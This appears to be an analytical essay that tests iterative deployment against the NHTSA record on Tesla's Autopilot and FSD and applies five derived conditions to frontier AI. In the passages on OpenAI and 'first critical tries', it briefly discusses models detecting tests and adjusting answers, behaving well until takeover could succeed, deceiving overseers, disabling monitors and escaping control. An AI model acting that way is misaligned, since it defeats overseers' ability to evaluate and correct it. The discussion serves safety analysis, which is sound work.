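# When learning from deployment works as a safety strategy: the driver-assistance record and frontier AI

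## Driver assistance, its regulator and the practice of iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing a system in steps and using what people learn from each step to make the next one safer. Some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the agents built on them) count it among their safety methods. Carmakers have a longer record of it. For more than ten years Tesla has sold software that steers, accelerates and brakes on public roads, and it keeps updating that software in cars people already own. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has repeatedly investigated the results and publishes summaries of its findings, so outsiders can follow at least part of the learning, including what went badly.

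In iterative deployment, a developer releases a version to some users and observes the results through complaints, accident reports and telemetry, which is data the product sends back to its maker about how people use it and what happens when they do. Engineers diagnose the failures, write a fix and check that it works. If it does, the developer releases the system more widely, the larger group runs into failures that the smaller one did not, and the cycle repeats.

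In November 2026, Tesla began another round of deployment, sending version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) to what its head of AI software called a first wave of customers, with wide release due in December, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). The company claimed a 25-fold improvement in the rate of "critical interventions" but did not define the term or give the baseline, so people outside Tesla could not use the figure to check how the new version performed.

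An earlier cycle of deployment and correction took years. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it wrote software to detect when the cameras could not see well and warn the driver. On 28 November 2023 a Tesla running FSD had a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes the regulator had identified if it had been installed in the cars. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency still did not know in March 2026 when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

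### Level 2 driver assistance

The industry uses a scale from the engineering society SAE that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Level 2 software steers and controls speed at the same time while a human supervises throughout. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* groups Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems, which are meant to do the whole driving task, within defined conditions, without a driver's involvement. Waymo's driverless cars are automated driving systems. Tesla classes both of its driver-assistance products, Autopilot and FSD, as Level 2.

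Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. FSD, which Tesla labelled "Beta" and later "Supervised", attempts more. It chooses a path using traffic signals, other vehicles, pedestrians and the road itself, and it drives through junctions, makes turns and changes lanes. The two products can therefore fail in different places, so a finding about how Autopilot holds a lane on a motorway is poor evidence about how FSD responds to a red light. Digital Trends, whose chronology of the Tesla investigations runs to late 2026, cautions against applying findings about one product to the other. NHTSA also distinguishes them. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for separate mileage totals for FSD, Autopilot, Navigate on Autopilot, cruise control alone and manual driving (*Information Request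 ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

A Level 2 car relies on its driver for safety because its software will sometimes make mistakes. The driver must be watching, notice the error and have time to correct it. Any of these can fail even when the software performs as its engineers intended. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the clearest evidence. Investigators examined 956 reported crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, and in 145 it left the road on a slippery surface. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver's attention were too weak for a system that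 took so much control and was so easy to switch on.

In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA asks whether the software sometimes makes a manoeuvre so unexpectedly that even a careful driver cannot step in. Some drivers described lane changes into oncoming traffic with little notice. NHTSA says in the same document that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible for it. That rule settles who must answer for a crash, but not whether the combination of driver and software was safe.

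What a company tells its customers also affects how they supervise the system. The July 2026 letter asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, implied more capability than the system has. One was Musk's qualified yes to a driver who asked about texting at the wheel. Tesla now checks drivers' attention mainly with a cabin camera. Digital Trends notes that, according to the company's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

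### How NHTSA investigates a defect

NHTSA does most of this work after a car is on sale. Its Office of Defects Investigation collects reports from owners, companies and the press, and opens a case when they form a pattern. Of the 58 incidents behind the traffic-violation case, 44 came from owners' complaints and 14 from company crash reports and the media. The company reports are required by the 2021 Standing General Order, since amended three times, under which named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes involving Level 2 or automated driving systems. Investigators may also do some checking themselves before opening a case. In the traffic-violation case, they worked with the Maryland transport authority and state police and found several incidents at a single junction in Joppa, which suggested a repeatable fault.

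The first formal stage is a preliminary evaluation, in which the office assesses how widespread the problem is, how often it occurs and how dangerous it may be. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, describes it as the first step before the agency can seek a recall. The office typically sends the manufacturer a long list of questions, such as NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) in the traffic-violation case. These letters have legal force. The one Tesla received in July 2026 contained 24 requests and set out penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million, for failing to answer completely and on time.

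If the concern remains, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which involves more work. According to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026), the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall. For Autopilot, investigators gathered more crash data, drove the cars, compared Tesla's system with other makers' systems and brought in specialists on how people behave when they share control with a machine.

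In a recall, a manufacturer formally admits a safety defect and plans a correction, called the remedy. An over-the-air remedy is a software update sent to the car, so the owner need not visit a garage. Manufacturers file many recalls without waiting for an order from the agency. NHTSA discussed its Autopilot findings with Tesla in the last quarter of 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. According to Digital Trends, it did so voluntarily and without agreeing with the agency's analysis. The remedy made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver and allowed the car to suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. These changes were meant to improve the driver's supervision and did not alter how Autopilot steers.

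A fault in Tesla's power steering went through every step described so far. Owners complained that the wheel had become stiff or would not turn, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in July 2023 and upgraded it in early 2024. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 with an over-the-air update, and the agency then closed its file. Even in this case, the investigation did not clearly cause the fix. The Straits Times' *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs* reports that Tesla said the recall was not a response to the investigation.

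In the optional last stage, a recall query, NHTSA examines whether the remedy in a finished recall was adequate. It opened one on Waymo on 6 November 2026. Waymo had sent its robotaxis an update to keep them from passing stopped school buses, but reports of violations continued after the company said every affected car had it, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026).

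### The investigations from 2021 to December 2026

Two lines of investigation matter most here, one into Autopilot and one into FSD.

| Date | Step | Product | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Preliminary evaluation of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles | Autopilot | about 765,000 |
| 8 June 2022 | Upgrade to engineering analysis | Autopilot | 2,031,220 by its close |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla's recall over weak controls against misuse | Autopilot | 2,031,220 |
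| 25 April 2024 | End of the engineering analysis; start of a recall query on the remedy | Autopilot | not stated |
| 17 October 2024 | Preliminary evaluation of crashes in reduced visibility | FSD | 2,410,002 |
| 7 October 2025 | Preliminary evaluation of traffic violations | FSD | 2,882,566 |
| 18 March 2026 | Upgrade of the visibility case to engineering analysis | FSD | 3,203,754 |

The last column counts the cars with the product, not the cars that crashed. The 2021 case began with 11 crashes, at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. The visibility case began with four crashes and had grown to nine, one of them fatal, when NHTSA upgraded it. NHTSA's opening document for the upgraded case (2026) adds six more recent incidents for analysis. It also raises the concern that Tesla's warning system, in both its original and updated versions, does not detect glare or dust in time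 to alert the driver. NHTSA is still investigating these suspicions and has not found that FSD has a defect in either case.

None of the three open cases had produced a public result by late 2026. The oldest, the recall query on Autopilot, has been open for more than two and a half years. Digital Trends' chronology lists no outcome for it and no further step in the traffic-violation case. In the visibility case, Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August.

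Tesla has kept changing its cars in the meantime. On 13 October, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash cannot yet count as an FSD failure, although it closely resembles the collisions that started the 2021 case. Tesla released version 15 five weeks after the crash. It also plans to remove the human supervisor, and said on its October earnings call that the first customers' cars could join its Robotaxi service around the second quarter of 2027.

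Europe, unlike the United States, requires approval before sale. The Dutch vehicle authority gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026. Tesla has since offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" there, after Germany's transport ministry called the original name misleading. On 1 December the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, wrote in its *Q&A* (2026) that member states might vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December.

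### Five conditions

Learning from deployment can serve as a safety strategy where five conditions hold, each of which the argument for the practice takes for granted.

1. People can observe the system's failures and count them against its exposure, meaning the miles, conversations or agent hours over which those failures occurred.
2. The harm that one failure, or many linked failures, can do before anyone is able to react has a justified upper limit.
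3. Investigators can trace a harm back to its cause.
4. The system stays the same for long enough that people can study it, and the data reach people outside the company that made it.
5. Someone has the power to make the company fix a defect and to check that the fix worked.

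## The argument for learning from deployment and what it assumes

OpenAI published its fullest case for iterative deployment, *How we think about safety and alignment*, in early 2025. The company says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a person at cognitive work, to arrive in a sudden jump. A developer who expects a jump can only practice for it, by treating weak systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI gives this as its reason for at first withholding its language model GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

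OpenAI also says that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI. Both could be true even if the company learned nothing about safety, so they do not support the claim that deployment makes the next system safer.

The company qualifies that claim by calling lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that a future model's risks could outweigh its benefits, in which case it might give access only to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself. An earlier OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, said that the balance of benefit and harm could shift and that the company would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

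Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, argued that the 2025 post put the burden of proof in the wrong place because it favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The company had already released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, beginning with a small version, which looks much like the practice it now recommends.

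### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. Testing before release misses some serious failures. OpenAI repeated this in July 2026, in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after a long-running model behaved in ways its tests had not captured. Models can also recognise a test and adjust their answers, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. This premise needs none of the five conditions, because it is the reason for learning from use in the first place.
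2. Use reveals those failures. People must be able to observe them and count them against exposure. A failure that nobody notices teaches nothing.
3. The harm done while revealing them is tolerable. This needs a justified upper limit on severity.
4. Developers can find the causes. Investigators must be able to trace a harm back to its source, and the system must stay the same for long enough to study. If outsiders are to believe the diagnosis, they need the data too.
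5. The fixes hold. Someone must have the power to require a fix and check it, and checking it means counting failures against exposure again afterwards.
6. The lesson carries over to the next system. A stable system lets people learn about that system, but the next one must also resemble it in whatever respect caused the failure. None of the five conditions guarantees this, and OpenAI relies on continuous progress to supply it.

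If testing misses serious failures, a developer cannot use the same tests to show that the harm from those failures will be tolerable. It needs some other ground for confidence, such as a limit on what the system can reach or a person who can reliably step in. In a Level 2 car, the driver is supposed to step in, but the Autopilot investigation showed how weak that protection can be.

### Older theories of trial and error

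In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem that iterative deployment is meant to solve. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve this, so he advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to discover and correct, and to keep alternatives open.

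His advice covers three of the five conditions: visible failures, limited harm and the power to make changes. He worried that technologies become too fixed to change. Software also creates the opposite problem, because a system that keeps changing is hard to study. Over-the-air updates make correction easier than he could have expected, but a product can still spread while people are learning about it. For example, the number of cars in NHTSA's FSD visibility case grew by about a third between the case's opening and its upgrade.

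The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more optimistic about learning from mistakes. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked the demand for "trial without error", which would bar people from trying anything until they had shown it would do no harm. He argued that trials uncover dangers nobody predicted, and that a society that forbids trials also loses the safety improvements that would have followed. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. He thought anticipation made sense where people could predict a danger and knew how to prevent it, but otherwise he generally favoured resilience.

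Wildavsky had to answer the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argued against nuclear power in 1980. Goodin accepted trial and error only where people have good reason to expect small errors and can recognise and correct them immediately. These are close to the conditions on severity, observation and remedy. Wildavsky's case also depends on many people trying different things, so that one mistake stays local and others can learn from it. A carmaker that sends the same software to a million cars is running only one trial, as is an AI company whose customers all use the same model.

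Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly. Several match the five here: those in charge should monitor the risks, contain them as far as they reasonably can, scale up deliberately and be willing to stop. Another is that there should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, which would count against exposing the public to risk to learn something a developer could have learned in private.

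Van de Poel also sets conditions that concern the people in the experiment. They should know about it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. The five conditions concern whether deployment teaches anyone how to make a system safer, so they leave these out. A deployment could meet all five and still be unfair to a pedestrian who never agreed to share the road with the system. Van de Poel, in turn, does not separately require that the technology stay the same or that outsiders be able to trace each harm to its cause.

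### Failures that must not happen once

Learning from deployment assumes that people can still act after a failure. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they will not be able to after the most important AI failure. He says developers must make a system safe on the "first critical try", the first time they run one powerful enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He does not claim that the problem would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he worries that simple, robust methods usually arrive late. For decades, most neural networks used sigmoid functions, which pass training signals badly through many layers, before researchers settled on a far simpler function that returns x if x is positive and zero otherwise. He expects developers to be using similarly flawed methods on the first critical try.

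Joe Carlsmith defines the idea more precisely in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. He ties it to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. This definition covers several scenarios, including one in which a single AI agent could take over by itself.

Like OpenAI's post, the replies draw on the idea of gradual progress. If capability grows in steps, developers will run many systems too weak to take over before they run one that could. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects several of these replies. Paul Christiano objects that developers can still learn before the critical try even if they must succeed on it, and he expects a lot of feedback from experiments. Sam Marks points out that AI systems may start to deceive people before they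 are good at it, which would give developers a chance to catch them and try again. Carlsmith makes a similar point about failed takeover attempts. He adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes building and testing safeguards that catch a misaligned model and let developers correct course, without relying on getting alignment right at the outset.

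The dispute depends on whether earlier trials resemble the critical one. A system that would act badly only when it expected to succeed would behave well in every earlier trial, so its good record would be no evidence of how it would behave in the critical one. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the concern is that the kind of rehearsal that worked for the moon landing may not be possible with AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, disputes the premise that AI progress is continuous. He argues that several OpenAI releases felt like jumps, including GPT-4 and o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He worries more about future jumps, because a new capability could make existing safety methods stop working and make failures more dangerous at the same time. He still supports iterative deployment for current models, provided that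 developers use it partly to "figure out when to stop". He also thinks a company can be bolder when it keeps control of a model and can switch it off.

Steady progress makes early warnings more likely, but harm may not rise as steadily as capability. A model could improve gradually and still become much more dangerous once it learns to disable its monitor. Near such a threshold, trial and error is a poor main strategy because a single trial could cause a disaster. It can still work further from the threshold, but someone has to show before release that the system is not close to it.

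### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries already make arguments of that kind, called safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

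To build a safety case, engineers identify the hazards, assess and control the risk from each, decide how much risk is acceptable and record their reasoning. They often draw the argument as a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and to the reasons that evidence is good enough. The developer therefore has to justify release in advance, whereas under the reading of OpenAI's post that Brundage objected to, critics would have to justify stopping it.

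Feakins and colleagues think that frontier AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" from older industries without enough of the method. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Most of the AI safety cases they discuss concentrate on the decision to deploy and rest, in effect, on the developer having tested the system and found no problem. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of that process. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company already planned to do.

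If tests cannot anticipate every behaviour, as the argument for learning from deployment assumes, then a safety case that relies on an AI model's good behaviour in tests is weak for the same reason. A safety case based on containment could be stronger. It would argue that even if the model behaves badly, the damage would be limited by what the model can reach and how quickly people can stop it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz similarly says he could accept some interference with other people's systems during training if the damage were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and the company did pay, but not if the damage had no limit.

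Used this way, a safety case would support iterative deployment by justifying the claim that the harm will be tolerable. Developers could then learn from use within the limit and revise the case as they learned. Feakins and colleagues also want a safety case to be revised in this way throughout a system's life.

OpenAI has moved in this direction since 2025. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal to external use. It made changes after a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face convinced it that sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models, were not enough on their own. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Even so, in its guidelines, which Mowshowitz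 quotes, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard for them to match the standards of aviation or nuclear power. The same complexity is a reason to doubt that lessons from one model will carry over to the next.

The company's leaders went further in December. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. This position differs greatly from the view that developers should release a model to find out whether it is safe. Altman and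 Brockman left open who would enforce the thresholds.

### A case that went well: unexpected braking

Tesla's trouble with unexpected braking is close to an example of learning from deployment working as intended. In late 2021, complaints of "phantom braking" began to climb among owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars, who said the car had slowed sharply for no reason while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. When NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 16 February 2022, its *ODI Resume* (2022) listed 354 complaints, no reported crashes and an estimated 416,000 cars covered. By 4 May NHTSA had 758 complaints, according to its first request to Tesla for information (NHTSA, 2022). More than two years later, NHTSA (2024) asked Tesla to update parts of its answer.

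The agency closed the case on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives the final figures:

| | |
|---|---|
| Cars covered | 695,000 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 |
| Reports held by Tesla | 25,731 |
| Total without duplicates | 25,900 |
| Crashes, injuries and deaths | 0 |
| Incidents reported in 2024 | 45 |
| Incidents reported in 2025 | 19 |
| Incidents reported in 2026, up to closure | 3 |

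In a typical event the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. It did not stop or leave its lane, and the driver usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA closed the case without any action by the manufacturer, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

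The failure was immediately obvious in use, because drivers felt the car brake and could see that the road ahead was empty. Even so, Tesla held about 22 reports for every complaint that reached NHTSA, so the public record showed only a small part of the problem. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) publicly lists all 1,182 complaints the agency received.

The harm also seems to have been tolerable. With no crashes in 25,900 reports, the crash rate is below about one in 8,600 reported events with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). That assumes the reports are independent and that people would have linked any crash to the braking, and neither is certain. NHTSA also counts 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If that count covers all the reports, the average affected car produced about seven of them, so they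 may not be independent. And if a car behind had hit a braking Tesla, the police might have blamed the following driver.

There is less public evidence about the cause. NHTSA says some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with the company's switch to cameras alone, but it does not say that the change caused the braking or describe what the updates altered.

The fall in complaints is the main evidence that the fix held. The number of complaints is the product of the miles driven with the feature on, the failures per mile, and the share of failures that people report. A safety improvement means fewer failures per mile, but complaints also fall if owners stop using the feature, sell the car, or get used to the braking and stop reporting it to the regulator.

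NHTSA's account shows that publicity affected reporting, with complaints rising around an earlier Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and related news coverage. Complaints more than doubled between mid-February and early May 2022, while Tesla was releasing its updates, but that does not show that the updates failed, since many owners may only then have learned where to complain. By the same reasoning, the three reports in 2026 do not by themselves show that the fault has almost gone.

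Still, the annual rate of reports fell roughly a hundredfold, from about 660 complaints to NHTSA in the first four months of 2022 to 19 reported incidents in all of 2025. It would be surprising if fading publicity explained all of that. The failure rate probably did fall, though the figures cannot show by how much, or whether the two 2022 updates or later software changes caused the drop. NHTSA describes the updates and then the decline, but does not say that the updates caused it.

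A better test would count sudden, unrequested slowdowns per million miles with the feature on, for each software version. It would also check for missed obstacles, because engineers can reduce false braking by making the software less ready to brake, and software that ignores more shadows might also ignore more real obstacles. Nothing in NHTSA's closing document suggests that this happened, but the complaint count could not have detected it, since complaints about phantom braking would fall either way.

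NHTSA wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The case covered only two model years and one kind of error, in which cars reacted to something that was not there. The FSD visibility case, which the agency opened in the meantime, concerns the opposite error, failing to respond to real hazards.

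## Failures that can be seen and counted

Drivers felt phantom braking as it happened, but missed hazards are harder to notice. A driver who brakes in time for a car hidden by glare may never learn that FSD had not detected it, so Tesla and NHTSA never hear about it either. Such a fault is a latent failure, which is present in a deployed system but not yet recognised by anyone.

Four things have to happen before anyone can learn from a failure and say how common it is:

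1. The event leaves a trace, such as a log entry, a video, a dent or a driver's memory.
2. The trace reaches someone who can act on it.
3. That person recognises it as a failure of the system.
4. Someone divides the number of failures by the exposure to get a rate.

Failures can go uncounted at several stages, and these losses multiply. If half of all failures leave a usable trace, half of those traces reach the manufacturer, and its staff recognise half of what they receive, the manufacturer counts one failure in eight, so its product looks eight times safer than it is. A company that makes reporting easier will record more failures even if its product stays the same.

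Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" feature, which lets owners call their car across a car park by phone, shows how easy the first three steps can be. The failures were mostly low-speed bumps into parked cars, garage doors and gates. The owner was supposed to be watching, and the collision left a dent in the car. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, NHTSA closed its investigation on 6 April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had sent out fixes. Failures at speed on public roads are much harder to track.

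### Crashes that Tesla does not hear about

Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, points out that police crash records do not show whether driver-assistance software was running. Anyone studying the software must therefore rely on the driver, who may be dead, mistaken or worried about blame, or on the data in the car.

Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company only if they have a mobile signal and the crash has not damaged the antenna. Even then, Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). These devices are airbags, seat belt pre-tensioners, and the mechanism in the bonnet that softens the impact on a pedestrian. In NHTSA's 2021 crash databases, airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that police reported.

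The share of crashes Tesla learns of may not be exactly 18%, because pre-tensioners may fire when airbags do not, and owners report some crashes themselves. But reporting that depends on airbags will miss most minor collisions. NHTSA's investigators also found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla had not learned of through telemetry, and concluded that the company did not know of every Autopilot crash, "even for severe crashes".

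Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly when customers filed a claim, after which the company would gather information or inspect the car. Tesla therefore probably hears about a larger share of its crashes than its competitors do of theirs, and a simple count of reports would make it look worse because it has better telemetry. NHTSA thought telemetry explained only part of the difference between Tesla and the others. Besides counting reports, it examined what had happened in each crash, including how long the driver could have seen the hazard.

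### The audit of late reports

Tesla must also pass on what it learns. Under the Standing General Order, it had to report many of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. NHTSA opened an audit on 19 August 2025 after noticing that numerous Tesla reports concerned crashes from several months earlier or more (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla had filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others one after another, and it blamed a problem with its data collection. Tesla said it had fixed the problem (NHTSA, 2025; Claims Journal, 2025).

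The agency's questions show several places where a report can get lost. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter of 25 September, NHTSA listed 123 reports and asked Tesla to explain each delay. It asked about failures in the databases that Tesla searches for crashes, interruptions in telemetry, and communication modules in the cars that were faulty for reasons other than crash damage.

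NHTSA sent a second letter with the same title, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), on 10 October. It said it understood that some data sources meant to identify reportable crashes had not been doing so, and that Tesla had gone back to search the older data. It also asked what Tesla meant by some of the sources it had named for its late reports, including privacy requests, emails asking for data, and "Employee Verbal Notification". If the labels mean what they seem to, Tesla learned of some crashes because a customer asked for their own data or an employee mentioned a crash.

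Some crashes may be missing from the reports altogether. NHTSA said in September that it had received information about customers' claims describing crashes that Tesla may not have reported. In October it asked how Tesla handles a claim that its telemetry does not support, and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people and that Tesla attributed to a drunk driver. NHTSA had not found that Tesla broke the rules.

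The reporting deadline starts when a company receives notice, so a company that learns about a crash late can report it late without breaking the order. That delay holds up learning as much as one that breaks the order. One of the 123 reports, number 13781-7181, also appears in NHTSA's list of crashes in the FSD visibility case. Tesla reported the fatal crash in that case seven months after it happened. NHTSA has not said when Tesla first learned of the crash, so outsiders cannot tell how much sooner Tesla could have started on the update that followed.

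Tesla sent its first answers on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently, arguing that they reveal how it identifies and investigates incidents. The audit has no known outcome, and Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) still listed it as open in late April 2026. The public therefore has Tesla's short explanation of the delays, but no finding from NHTSA on what caused them or whether more reports are outstanding.

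### Recognising a failure in the data

A company can receive data about a failure without identifying the failure. In the visibility case, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from finding and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. Labels are tags on a record that state, for example, which software was on. If they are missing or inconsistent, a search for FSD crashes returns only some of them. NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported the relevant crashes for parts of the period as a result.

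Investigators with much better evidence also struggled. NHTSA could not classify 131 (14%) of the 956 reported Autopilot crashes it reviewed, including four fatal ones. Another 81 were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it was not fully engaged. Investigators studied video, logs and data from the car's event data recorder in depth for the 446 older crashes. For the 510 more recent ones, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some. Where those were missing, they used Tesla's list of what evidence existed to decide how confident to be.

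In 55 of the older crashes, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident, and in 43 of them the crash followed less than five seconds later. A count of only the crashes with Autosteer on at impact would leave out all 55, although NHTSA considered Autopilot's design a key contributor to them.

### Why miles per crash mislead

Even a complete list of crashes would not give a failure rate without the miles driven. NHTSA's reporting order does not require companies to provide mileage, so, as Goodall notes, researchers cannot calculate crash rates from the agency's data. For years the only national rates for Level 2 systems were those Tesla chose to publish.

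The Autopian's *Is Tesla Miscounting Crashes To Make Autopilot Seem Safer?* (2024) quotes Tesla's figures for the second quarter of 2024: one crash for every 6.88 million miles with Autopilot, one for every 1.45 million miles in Teslas without it, and one for every 670,000 miles in the United States generally. By these figures, Autopilot seems about ten times safer than the average car.

Those figures may not count the same kind of crash. NHTSA says Tesla typically gives its rates in miles per pyrotechnic deployment. If the national figure covers all police-reported crashes, and 18% of those involve airbags, then the average American car has an airbag crash about every 3.7 million miles (670,000 divided by 0.18). Autopilot's advantage would then fall from a factor of ten to less than two. This correction is too crude to use as an estimate, since it also implies that Teslas without Autopilot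 crash about two and a half times as often as the average car. Pyrotechnic seat-belt pre-tensioners may fire in milder crashes than airbags do, and telemetry may record some crashes that nobody reports to the police. Still, the correction shows that the choice of which crashes to count can change the result more than fivefold.

Autopilot and manual miles also come from different roads. Suppose that every car, however it is driven, crashes once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, Autopilot will show one crash per 3.1 million miles and manual driving one per 1.3 million. Autopilot will look 2.4 times safer even though it has no effect on crashes.

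A crash rate for Level 2 software also depends on the driver. An error that the driver corrects in time causes no crash, so the software could make more errors without changing the published figure, as long as drivers caught them. Miles per crash with a human supervisor are therefore weak evidence of how safe the same software would be once Tesla removes the supervisor.

In January 2023 Tesla also revised the crash rates it had published for past quarters, explaining that its data had included crashes in which no airbag or other restraint deployed, duplicate crashes, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. Goodall compared the new figures with archived copies of the old ones and found that the revision lowered Autopilot's reported crash rate by as much as 10.8% in one quarter and raised it by 12.7% in another, with an average reduction of 3.6%.

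The comparison group changed more, because Tesla merged two rates it had been publishing separately: manual driving with its active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and manual driving without them. For the second quarter of 2020, the old rates were 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 64.1 without, and the merged rate was 61.3. Goodall calculated that, to produce this average, cars without the features must have driven about 86% of the manual miles. That is hard to believe, because emergency braking switches itself on at the start of every drive, and a study of cars brought in for servicing found 93% of front crash prevention systems turned on.

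The revision made Autopilot look better. Its crash rate in that quarter had been half the rate for manual driving with the safety features on. After the revision, it was a third of the merged manual rate. Goodall considered whether Tesla had classified the features unusually or left out some data, but could not tell from published figures.

Finally, Tesla published its averages without crash counts, so readers could not tell a real improvement from chance. Between the second quarters of 2023 and 2024, Autopilot's figure rose from 6.18 to 6.88 million miles per crash, or about 11%. Crash counts vary randomly, and a change of that size would stand out from chance only if each quarter had about 670 crashes. At one crash per 6.5 million miles, that would take more than 4 billion Autopilot miles per quarter. Goodall cites just over 3 billion for all years up to 2020, so the improvement was probably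 within the range of chance.

### What near misses add

Crashes are rare, so waiting for them is a slow way to find a fault. When NHTSA opened the traffic-violation case on 7 October 2025, only 14 of its 58 incidents were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody. In the other 44, drivers or journalists described a Tesla that had run a red light, entered an oncoming lane or made a similar error without hitting anything.

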